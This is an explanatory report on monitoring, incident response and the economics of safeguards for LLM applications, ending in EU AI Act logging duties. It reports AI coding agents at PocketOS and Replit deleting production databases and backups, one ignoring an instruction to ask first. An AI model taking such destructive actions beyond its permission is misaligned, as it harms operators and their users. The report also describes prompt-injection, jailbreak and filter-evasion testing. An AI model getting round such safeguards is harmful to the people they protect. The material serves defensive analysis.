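The disruption lasted much longer than the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* also describes a 30-hour timeline, but he wrote it before he had the data back, so full recovery probably took longer. The harm from an outage grows by the hour, and restoring service quickly can reduce it even when nobody could have stopped the deletion.

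Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, it later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The policy had evidently not covered the agent's request.

A delay of this kind changes the event speed, because the data disappears from the application at once but is permanently lost only after 48 hours. A company with a daily review and a twelve-hour response would need at most 36 hours, so it could cancel any deletion it recognised as a mistake. The same monitoring would be useless against a deletion that became permanent in nine seconds.

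### Approval steps and backups

An approval step makes a fast action wait for a person. It has to be part of the software, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first, as Lemkin's did. In August 2025, to reduce the risk of prompt injection, Salesforce began requiring human confirmation for several standard actions of its AI agents, including cancelling an order and resetting a password.

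Whether an approval step prevents harm depends on who gives the approval. If hidden text in a document tells an assistant to cancel an order, the customer can refuse when the assistant asks for confirmation. But a customer who is trying to get a false refund will confirm it, so an employee has to approve larger payments from the shop's refund tool.

Having a person approve every action would take too long. If an agent performs 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the checks take almost 17 hours. If only five of those actions delete data, checking just the deletions takes five minutes. With only five requests, the reviewer is also less likely to approve a dangerous action out of habit.

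Backups limit the loss when approval fails, as long as the same mistake cannot destroy them. Suppose an agent attempts one deletion a year that would destroy data worth $100,000. If approval stops 90% of such attempts and backups restore the data in 95% of the remaining cases, the expected loss is $500 a year. If the deletion also removes the backups, as it did at PocketOS, the expected loss rises to $10,000 a year. A company can avoid losing its backups this way by keeping a copy that the agent cannot delete with its credentials.

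The interval between backups determines how much recent data is lost. With one backup a day, a company loses half a day's changes on average. Replit now keeps a continuous history of production databases, and by default a user can restore a database to any second of the past seven days.

Seven days is enough for a sudden deletion, which people notice quickly, but it can be too short for a slow fault. Suppose an agent enters a few wrong refund amounts every day and the shop notices after ten days. By then, the default history no longer includes a correct version. Even within the seven days, restoring an old version discards the valid changes made since then, so later detection means losing more of them. When errors accumulate gradually, recovering from a backup therefore depends on monitoring that catches them early.

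Users can change the length of the history or turn it off. An outside assessor can learn from Replit's documentation which backups are available, but not whether a particular application has them.

### Response steps for an LLM application

After an operator detects an incident, the right response depends on how the harm continues. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre matches containment steps to types of incident. The table lists its main steps and adds the return to an earlier version. "Poisoned" here means that an attacker has planted false information or instructions in the text.

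| Step | Loss it limits | Loss it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool or make it read-only | Further harmful actions by the application, such as false refunds | Theft by someone who uses a stolen token directly |
| Revoke tokens | Further access by anyone who holds them | Misuse of data already copied |
| Return to an earlier prompt or model version | Further bad answers or actions caused by the new version | Harm from answers that people have already acted on |
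| Clear poisoned memory or documents | Repeated attacks whenever the application retrieves the text | Harm from actions the text has already caused |
| Restore data from a backup | Lost or altered records, and a longer outage | Disclosure of the data to a thief |

In the Drift case, neither disabling the chatbot while leaving the tokens active nor returning to an earlier model would have stopped the thieves. At Replit and PocketOS, the data was gone before anyone could take any of the first four steps, although disabling the agent's access could have prevented another deletion.

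An operator often has to act before it knows the cause of an incident. The Isle of Man guidance recommends stopping ongoing harm first and choosing reversible steps. The shop can meet both conditions by making all of its assistant's tools read-only. Customers can still ask about their orders while staff find out whether the false refunds came from a new prompt, a planted document or a dishonest customer. A read-only tool can still leak data, so if the shop suspected a leak, it would also have to disconnect the order records.

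As in the sycophancy case, changing the prompt is usually faster than returning to an earlier model. A business that uses a supplier's model can return to an earlier one only while the supplier still offers it.

Clearing poisoned text takes more care, because the application may have copied it into its memory. Deleting only the original document then leaves the poisoned text in memory, and deleting only the memory lets the application fetch the document again. The operator has to remove both and block the source, but should first save a copy as evidence where the application can't reach it.

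If the operator knows when the poisoned text arrived, it may be able to restore the agent's memory to an earlier state. Replit's rollback for development work, for example, restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory to the same point. A rollback helps only if that point is before the attack, which is one reason to log every change to an agent's memory.

Some steps are outside the operator's control. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Their response time therefore included the time they took to read Salesloft's notice. An operator can shorten this delay by listing in advance every credential, who can revoke it, and how to reach that person at night.

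Containment can also interrupt service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September to strengthen its security and brought it back on 16 September, so customers had no Drift chatbot on their websites for eleven days.

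## An experiment that priced three safeguards

The earlier estimate for approval steps and backups used invented success rates. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings, 2025) measured how often three safeguards stopped attacks on a small LLM application and converted the results into dollars. All three safeguards are preventive, and the study includes no monitoring or response, but its figures allow a rough estimate of what monitoring is worth before and after an operator installs a strong preventive control.

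### The application, the attacks and the safeguards

The researchers built a question-answering service around a store of 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. For each question, the software searched the store for similar lines. If any were similar enough, it added them to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answered without them. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, small enough to run on a laptop.

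The researchers attacked the service in five ways using Garak, an open-source program that sends hostile prompts to an application and scores the replies. They assumed a range of losses for each type of attack.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Lowest, most likely and highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of personal data | Asks for names and social security numbers | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 |
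| Latent injection | Hides instructions in retrieved text | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 |
| Prompt injection | Puts hostile instructions in the prompt itself | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 |
| Divergence | Tries to make the model repeat a given string | $100, $1,000, $10,000 |
| Attack generation | Uses a second model to write prompts that provoke particular failures | $500, $5,000, $100,000 |

The safeguards act at different points. Attribute-based access control determines whether the application may retrieve a document, based on facts about the user, the document and the situation. Redaction happens after retrieval. In this experiment, Microsoft's Presidio software replaced names, numbers and other personal details in the retrieved text before the text reached the model. The output filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks the finished answer against written rules and substitutes a safe reply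 if the answer breaks one.

### From attack attempts to dollars

The researchers first estimated the probability that an attack succeeds. If s of n attempts succeeded, they used Laplace's rule of succession:

**Probability of success = (s + 1)/(n + 2)**

All 50 attempts to extract personal data from the unprotected service succeeded, which gives an estimated success probability of 51/52, or about 0.98. With redaction, none of the 50 succeeded, which gives 1/52, or about 0.02. The rule never gives zero, because 50 failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail.

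They then simulated each attack 10,000 times. In each run, the attack succeeded at random with the estimated probability. If it succeeded, the program drew a loss from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest loss to the most likely one, then falls the same way to the highest. The average over all runs is the expected loss. The runs also show how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

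The expected loss is easy to check without a simulation, because the mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, most likely and maximum values. For personal data that mean is $185,000, and multiplying it by 51/52 gives about $181,400, compared with $181,223 in the simulation. The same calculation for all five classes gives a total of about $313,600, compared with $313,712 in the study.

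The last step compares the fall in expected loss with the price of the safeguard:

**Return on control = (expected loss without the control − expected loss with it) / cost of the control**

Moulton and colleagues assumed that every safeguard costs $30,000 a year. Access control reduced the expected loss by $294,746, from $313,712 to $18,966. That reduction is 9.82 times the assumed cost, which agrees with the published 9.83 apart from rounding.

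### The results

The upper rows show how many attacks succeeded.

| | No safeguard | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of personal data (50 attempts) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection (160) | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection (500) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Divergence (180) | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| Attack generation (25) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
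| Expected loss | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Return on control | | 9.83 | 5.97 | 0.05 |

Access control cut the expected loss by about 94%. Redaction stopped the leaks of personal data but had almost no effect on anything else. It still earned a high return because the assumed losses from those leaks make up more than half of the total.

The output filter's return of 0.05 is probably noise from the simulation. In the three most expensive classes, the same number of attacks succeeded with and without the filter, so the expected losses should be the same. The simulated losses differ slightly because 10,000 random draws do not give the same average every time. Calculating the losses directly gives a return just below zero, since five more divergence attacks succeeded with the filter. That rise, like the small ones under access control, could easily be chance. Moulton and colleagues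 suggest that better rules, or checks earlier in the process, might make the filter useful, so the result is evidence against this configuration only.

### How far the returns apply elsewhere

The figure for access control is the least realistic of the three. The researchers simulated the safeguard by blocking the whole data store, which held only personal data, so the application could retrieve nothing, even for honest users. Real access control has to give some users access. The shop's assistant, for example, must be able to look up a customer's own order. If one attack in ten came from an account with permission to see the data, the expected loss from leaks would be about $21,000 instead of less than $4,000.

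IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) provides some outside evidence that access control matters. It reports that 92% of organisations that had a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. Across all the organisations in the same research, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. Some of the difference may arise because a company that has just had a breach is more likely to judge its controls improper.

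The model was also unusually easy to attack. Moulton and colleagues assume that it is representative of modern models, but a stronger model would probably resist more attacks without safeguards, so a safeguard would have less to prevent. If the expected loss from attacks on the unprotected service had been half as large, and the expected loss with access control had still been $18,966, the return on access control would have been about 4.6.

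The experiment was designed with equal costs for all safeguards so that differences in return would reflect only differences in effect. An operator therefore cannot use it to determine which safeguard is the best value. If access control cost $60,000 and redaction $20,000, their returns would be about 4.9 and 9.0, reversing their order.

The study also does not model how often attacks occur. Its total is the expected loss from one attack of each class, but the $30,000 is a yearly cost, so the published returns apply only if each class of attack happens once a year. If each happened once every ten years, access control would save slightly less than it costs.

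There is little evidence of how often attacks happen in practice. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), based on the insurer's own claims, found no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of AI agents in the first half of 2026. IBM studied only organisations that had already had a data breach, and about one in five of them reported an attack on their AI models or applications. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither gives the number of attacks per application per year.

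The assumed losses may be much too low. Moulton and colleagues took them from IBM's 2024 breach report but do not explain how they converted its figures. The average breach that year cost $4.88 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), while the highest loss in the study is $500,000. For prompt injection, IBM now reports an average of $5.89 million, nearly 40 times the study's maximum of $150,000. But IBM's averages include only incidents serious enough to count as breaches, and many successful injections probably do little harm. The ranking of the safeguards is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because in each of the three classes with the highest assumed losses, access control stopped at least as many attacks as redaction, and the output filter stopped none.

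### Monitoring before and after access control

Suppose the operator can also buy a monitoring programme for $30,000 a year, and that it cuts the loss by 37%, as the shop's daily review and twelve-hour response do. Without access control, the programme saves 37% of $313,712, or about $116,000, for a return of about 3.9. With access control already in place, it saves 37% of $18,966, or about $7,000, for a return of about 0.23.

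The order in which the operator buys the two controls changes the return on each, but not the final result.

| Order of purchase | Return on the first control | Return on the second control |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, then monitoring | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| Monitoring, then access control | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Either way, the expected loss ends up at about $11,900. A return on control therefore means little unless the operator states which other controls it already has. The same applies to the study's own safeguards, which the researchers tested only one at a time. Redaction returned 5.97 on the unprotected service. With access control already in place, only about $3,200 of expected loss from leaks remains, so preventing those leaks with redaction would return at most about 0.1.

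*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes a similar case, using a framework that assigns safeguards cost levels instead of a single price. In one prompt-injection scenario, controls on how the application carries out tasks lowered the severity score from 7.5 to 5.3. Adding controls on the conditions the attacker needs beforehand raised the lowest cost level from 2 to 3 but left the score at 5.3.

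A return of 0.23 is not a good reason to skip monitoring, because it is based on one attack of each class a year. With five a year, the programme would more than pay for itself. The figure also depends on access control always working as it did in the test. If a fault disabled access control for a tenth of the year, the expected loss would rise to about $48,000 and the return on monitoring to about 0.6. Monitoring might also reveal the fault, which would be worth more than limiting the damage from individual attacks.

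All these figures assume that losses grow over time, which is false when a single disclosure does all the damage, as when the application shows a stranger someone's social security number. If monitoring did not reduce losses from leaks of personal data but still cut losses from the other four classes by 37%, its return without access control would fall from 3.9 to about 1.6. But a thief who wanted all 100,000 lines would probably have to ask many questions, and monitoring could stop that theft partway through.

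### Detection time and loss in breach and insurance data

The 63% comes from a calculation about an imaginary shop. Data on real incidents could show whether organisations that detect attacks sooner lose less, but nearly all of it concerns ordinary cyberattacks rather than LLM applications.

IBM's 2025 report covers 600 organisations that had data breaches. Breaches that took less than 200 days to identify and contain cost $3.87 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.01 million. The 2026 averages were $4.32 million and $5.65 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. In both years, the shorter breaches cost about 23% less.

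This correlation does not establish that faster detection would save a quarter of the cost. Some breaches are harder to find and also cost more for other reasons. In the 2025 data, breaches of data spread across several environments took 276 days and cost $5.05 million, while breaches of data on the organisation's own premises took 217 days and cost $4.01 million. Complexity could explain much of both differences. The total also includes detection and escalation, which averaged $1.47 million, or about a third. A longer investigation can therefore raise the recorded cost even if the thief takes nothing more. IBM warns that the sample does not support statistical inference and that omitted variables might explain the results.

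Breaches that the organisation's own security team found also cost less on average ($4.18 million) than those that the attacker disclosed ($5.08 million). The attacker-disclosed breaches took only about 15% longer to identify and contain. Attackers often announce a breach because they want a ransom, so the two groups probably contain different kinds of attack.

Comparisons between companies with and without monitoring have similar problems. Sophos, which sells managed monitoring, commissioned a study of 282 insurance claims from 232 organisations and describes it in *Quantifying ROI*. IT-Online reports that the median claim was $75,000 for organisations with managed monitoring and $3 million for those with only protective software on their computers. This fortyfold difference is too large to credit to monitoring alone. Companies that pay for monitoring may also have better backups and more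 security staff. They may notice and claim for small incidents that other companies never find, which lowers their median claim without reducing any loss.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes attacks by Akira, a group that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom. Every victim that avoided full encryption had round-the-clock monitoring by people, but to judge how well monitoring works, a buyer needs to know how many of the monitored companies avoided encryption. At-Bay, which sells such monitoring, adds that none of its monitoring customers filed an Akira claim in 2025, but it does not say how many customers it had. Its explanation for why monitoring helps is plausible. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, and many reached encryption within hours or minutes, so a review the next morning would have been too late.

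Insurers also report different trends. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reports that claim severity fell by more than half in the first half of 2025. Allianz credits large companies' investment in security, detection and response. Coalition also saw severity fall in 2025 and partly credited faster incident response, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. But at Chubb, the average claim from large American companies nearly doubled in 2025, from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Chubb attributes the increase to business interruption, litigation and other causes. Better detection may have reduced losses at all three insurers, but these figures don't isolate its effect because too much else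 changed.

Allianz's head of cyber claims also says that a ransomware attack that reaches data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim contains early. This indicates how much an early response could save in an extreme case, but not the average saving, because some of the attacks contained early might have failed anyway.

The most convincing evidence of an effect comes from data on stolen payments. At-Bay reports how often victims of financial fraud recovered at least some of their money in 2024 and 2025, grouped by how soon they told the insurer.

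| Time until the victim told At-Bay | Victims who recovered some money |
|---|---|
| 0–3 days | 70% |
| 4–14 days | 53% |
| 15–30 days | 28% |
| More than 30 days | 27% |

Delay makes stolen money harder to recover because a bank can freeze it only while it is in an account the bank can reach, and each day gives the thief more time to move it abroad or convert it to cryptocurrency. Some of the difference may still come from the type of fraud, because victims may notice a large false invoice sooner than a series of small ones. At-Bay also counts partial recoveries, so its percentages do not measure the share of the money that victims got back.

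Of these cases, this one is most like the shop's false refunds, which are also payments to a thief. The time scale matters as much as the size of the difference. A shop that cut its delay from ten days to two might recover money noticeably more often, but cutting it from forty days to twenty would probably barely help.

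## A safety case that counts bans and fast patching

The experiment on three safeguards gave each attack a fixed chance of success, as if every attacker tried once and stopped. Real attackers can keep trying, but an operator that monitors its users can slow attackers down by banning them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure the extra hours attackers spend and convert them into a change in risk.

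A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. This one concerns an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, and none of the numbers come from a real product. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the case as one possible path among several for connecting tests of safeguards with decisions about releasing a model.

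The hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and screens prompts and answers with classifiers. It checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways past the safeguards) and updates its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found. It then has to show that the assistant adds less risk than a threshold, T.

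### From testers' hours to added risk

The developer first pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the path to the harm. It records how many hours each tester spends getting past the safeguards and how many requests succeed. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same assistant without safeguards.

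Real bans would disrupt this test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. The penalty comes from a separate evaluation, in which other testers measure how long a banned person needs to regain access. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. The time needed to regain access is the return time R from the earlier calculation about bans, measured here in hours of effort instead of days.

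Suppose a tester spends 40 hours getting the harmful help, is banned six times, and needs 10 hours to recover from each ban. The total is 40 + 6 × 10 = 100 hours. To estimate how many attackers the extra 60 hours would deter, the developer needs to know how much time attackers are willing to spend. If the number still willing to continue halves every 30 hours, about 40% would persist for 40 hours but only about 10% for 100 hours.

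The last step converts persistence into risk. Suppose ten novices a year each attempt a fraud that would cost its victims $10 million if it succeeded. Each has a 1% chance of success without the assistant and a 5% chance with an unprotected assistant, which answers everything. The expected loss is $1 million a year without the assistant and $5 million with it, so the unprotected assistant adds $4 million a year. If attackers who give up on the assistant go back to a 1% chance, the added risk is $4 million a year times the share who persist.

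| Safeguards | Hours needed | Attackers who persist | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | $4.0 million |
| All except bans | 40 | 40% | $1.6 million |
| All, with three bans | 70 | 20% | $0.8 million |
| All, with six bans | 100 | 10% | $0.4 million |

With a threshold of $1 million a year, this developer could release the assistant only if it counted the bans. The number of bans depends on monitoring. A developer that noticed half as much suspicious activity might ban the tester three times instead of six, which would double the added risk.

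Clymer and colleagues' own model, which they call an uplift model, does not divide attackers into those who persist and those who give up. It calculates the risk in each situation as

**R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The added risk, or uplift, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the second case contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, but the definitions make the intended curve clear.)

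Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests per hour and needs E(r) extra hours to get r of them answered, then

**p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

With the safeguards, an attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success. If the safeguards add 100 hours, someone who would have needed 200 hours with the unprotected assistant needs 300. The estimated risk falls because some attackers stop before then.

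The test also needs an adjustment for patching. A tester who found a jailbreak could use it on every request in one sitting, whereas a real attacker might need only a few answers a day and lose the jailbreak at the next update. In the example case, the developer therefore updates the test version every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first.

### Response time as a safety margin

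The calculation describes the safeguards on the day of the test. Many more people try to get past them after release, and someone may find a jailbreak that works for almost any request. The developer in the paper keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The developer's forecast of the risk over the coming month must stay below T even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

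This condition can hold because novices need time to complete their attempts, so risk does not jump as soon as the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated many attempts that began at random times, made the safeguards fail completely on one date, and recorded how often attempts succeeded afterwards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. Both periods are illustrative, and the researchers call the choice of one month arbitrary.

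A simple version of the condition shows what a slow response costs. Let R₀ be the added risk before the failure, g the amount by which it grows each month afterwards, and L the response time in months. If the growth is steady, the developer needs

**R₀ + g · L ≤ T**

In the fraud example, R₀ is $0.4 million and T is $1 million. If the risk grows by $0.2 million a month after a failure, a developer that responds in one month lets it reach $0.6 million, which is within the threshold. One that takes four months lets it reach $1.2 million. To stay within $1 million, the slower developer would have to start at $0.2 million or less, which would take about 130 hours of barriers instead of 100.

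Clymer and colleagues' main claim starts the month when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote says the month covers both noticing and correcting the problem. The footnote's version is safer, because L in the formula has to include the time before anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a long gap, in which Anthropic's classifiers against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the company knows more about them, so the gap probably added less risk than it would have in the public product. But a safety case that assumed the classifiers were working everywhere would have been wrong for eleven months.

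Like other forms of response, this one is poorly suited to harm that happens quickly. Clymer and colleagues do not settle how to handle threats where an attacker needs the assistant for only a few days. One option is to restrict access from the start, as Anthropic did when it launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. That lowers the starting risk but also blocks biologists with legitimate questions.

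### Learning to block an attack from one example

A fast response helps only if the repair works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it. The study used six types of attack on three models of the time, including GPT-4o, each behind a filter that checked incoming prompts. The defenders saw one or more successful attacks of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on them, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defenders used these to improve their protection.

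The researchers compared five ways of doing so, and retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each type of attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% on average for new attacks of the same types, and by 93.6% for altered versions the defenders had not seen. These reductions are relative, so if 50 of 100 altered attacks had succeeded before, about three would still succeed. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

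The generated variations accounted for much of the improvement. When the defenders retrained the filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. With the full set of variations, about 1.3% succeeded.

In FAIR-CAM's terms, the experiment tested response but not recognition. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful attacks afterwards, and they gave the defenders the examples.

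Later studies confirm that recognition and response both matter. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter with fixed training caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of requests that used one of three disguises it had not seen. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a monitor designed to isolate the hostile part of each prompt caught four times as many attacks of new types as a detector that its developers kept retraining. Retraining is therefore a good way to stop repeats, but an operator may need a different method to find the first example of a new attack.

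*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes retraining a filter in a working product. Each update dealt with the threat that had prompted it. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, for example, the filter's score rose from about 22 to 99, above the 95 the operator required to deploy an update. The improvements also carried over to three published attack methods absent from the training data, on which the filter scored 92 to 97. Because each update also included all the earlier training data, the filter remained effective against old threats. The system from *AdaptiveGuard*, tested for comparison, did well on new disguises but scored only about 19 on the sovereignty misinformation, so a system that can adapt to new wording evidently won't always adapt to a new subject.

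Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a repeat of the Rapid Response method on about 16,000 prompts from human testers. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of the attacks and tested it on the later half. It reports that the success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test was more realistic than the original because people had written the attacks and the classifier had to handle what they tried next. The training also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

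Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days, but that harder cases would take weeks or months. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) admitted that the jailbreaks its testers had found "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but did not publish the times. Training is evidently a small part of the response, so an assessor should not take a fast experiment as evidence that a developer can fix jailbreaks quickly in practice.

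### Testers, attackers and shared methods

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose them so that the errors overstate the risk. It is hard to check whether the developer has done so for three of the inputs.

The testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring skilled people without shares in the company, paying them more when they succeed, and giving them all the resources a novice could get. Testers can also have advantages over attackers, as when Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which an ordinary user cannot see. But a small in-house team may miss what a crowd would find. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, lists among Anthropic's goals an internal team that finds more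 jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme together, so the company evidently did not assume that its team could already do this.

Anthropic's public challenge shows how hard it is to choose a single number for effort. Of 339 people who got past an earlier version of its classifiers on one question, only four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. That average leaves out the 335 who did not finish, so using it for every attacker would exaggerate the risk from people working alone. It would understate the risk if the fastest of the four published the method. The answers were also usually less detailed than those of an unprotected model, partly because testers stopped once they reached the pass mark. Anthropic has since noted that there is no agreed framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is, so two developers could score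 the same partial success differently.

An estimate of how many hours a jailbreak takes can also go out of date. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI's testers used to find a general jailbreak within minutes and later needed longer, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The time attackers are willing to spend is probably the weakest input, because it comes from surveys of experts. In the fraud example, the result changes greatly with the assumed rate at which attackers give up.

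| Number willing to continue halves every | Persist for 40 hours | Persist for 100 hours | Added risk with six bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 16% | 1% | $0.04 million |
| 30 hours | 40% | 10% | $0.4 million |
| 100 hours | 76% | 50% | $2.0 million |

The developer would easily meet its $1 million threshold in the first two cases and miss it in the last. Testing the safeguards cannot settle which case is right. Developers can learn something from the misuse they detect, but the people they catch may differ from those they miss.

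The example case also covers only novices. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 involving researchers whose work could have helped to develop such weapons. Anthropic banned accounts in response. It is not clear that these users intended harm, but people with laboratory training may need fewer answers than a novice, and a ban that sets users back ten hours matters little to an organisation with staff and money. A developer would need separate estimates for trained users and for organisations.

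The formula treats attempts as independent, so it can underestimate risk when attackers share methods. If one attacker spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and publishes it, the next may need only two. About 95% of attackers would then persist, and the added risk in the example would rise from $0.4 million to $3.8 million. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, but testers may never hear of a method that circulates in a private group. Their simulation of a sudden failure covers the worst case, but it assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers.

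Anthropic predicted in 2025 that an effective public jailbreak for its protected models would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If every day counted equally, the average added risk in the fraud example would be about $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year, and the higher figure would exceed the threshold. This calculation probably overstates the danger where attackers need weeks of continuous help, since a jailbreak that disappears after a day is of limited use to them. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025. It had also found none in private forums, but acknowledged that it might not have gained access to the right ones.

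### What developers have published

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have released a product on the basis of this model. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the closest example, also assumes that attackers need weeks or months of help, reports testers' hours, and treats fast repair as part of the protection. The company promises to investigate important changes in these assumptions and take corrective action within 30 days, almost the same deadline as in the hypothetical case.

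But Anthropic declined to calculate the risk because it did not think confident figures were feasible for an event with so little real-world data. Instead, it committed to placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again gave the result in words, describing the contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It also gave less weight to offline monitoring, in which slower but more capable classifiers review conversations later, because it had not found this useful enough to prioritise. Clymer and colleagues' patches depend partly on classifiers that flag jailbreaks in use, so a developer that relied less on such review would need another way to learn about jailbreaks, such as rewarding people who report them.

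By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing some probabilities for a different threat, new kinds of biological weapon. thezvi reports the estimates as a 1–10% chance that a given group makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplied together, these give 0.0005% to 0.2% for each group, a 400-fold range. thezvi considers the chances of an attempt and of later use too low, at least for large states. The estimates contain no term for testers' hours, bans or the speed of repair, so they can't show how much any of these reduces the risk.

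Two related models from other researchers could supply the attack side of a safety case, but the developer would still have to measure its own bans and repairs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. It adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model, with a factor of 1 for public access through a programming interface, less for restricted access and possibly more for a model that anyone can download. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attacker's chance of success with AI by the chance without it. For the best AI of the time, this ratio was above one in all but two of the paper's scenarios, assuming that defences did not improve.

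An outsider trying to complete Clymer and colleagues' calculation for Anthropic would have the hours four successful testers spent, a range of expected repair times and the later admission that repairs were slower than hoped. The two safeguards reports give neither the hours an attacker loses to a ban nor the distribution of how long attackers persist. In the fraud example, those two quantities determined whether the threshold was met.

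## Logging and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires logging, monitoring and incident reporting for some AI systems, whereas most operators choose what to log and Anthropic chooses what to publish about its safeguards. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose, so two applications built on the same model can face very different rules.

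### A ranking system and a support assistant

Suppose a software company sells a system that uses an LLM to rank job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, because it markets the system under its own name, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such a system for itself would be both.

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes employment among them. Some systems in the listed areas are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people. A system that ranks job applicants almost certainly profiles them.

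The shop's support assistant is not high-risk. The European Commission places chatbots in a class with transparency duties. Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI, and the assistant's provider must make its text detectable as AI-generated. The assistant's ability to pay refunds doesn't change its class, because AI agents are not a separate category. It could become high-risk if the shop also used it to judge customers' creditworthiness. Other laws still apply. For example, if the assistant shows one customer another's address, EU data-protection law may require the shop to notify an authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

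### The five duties

| Article | Who | Duty | Start date for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
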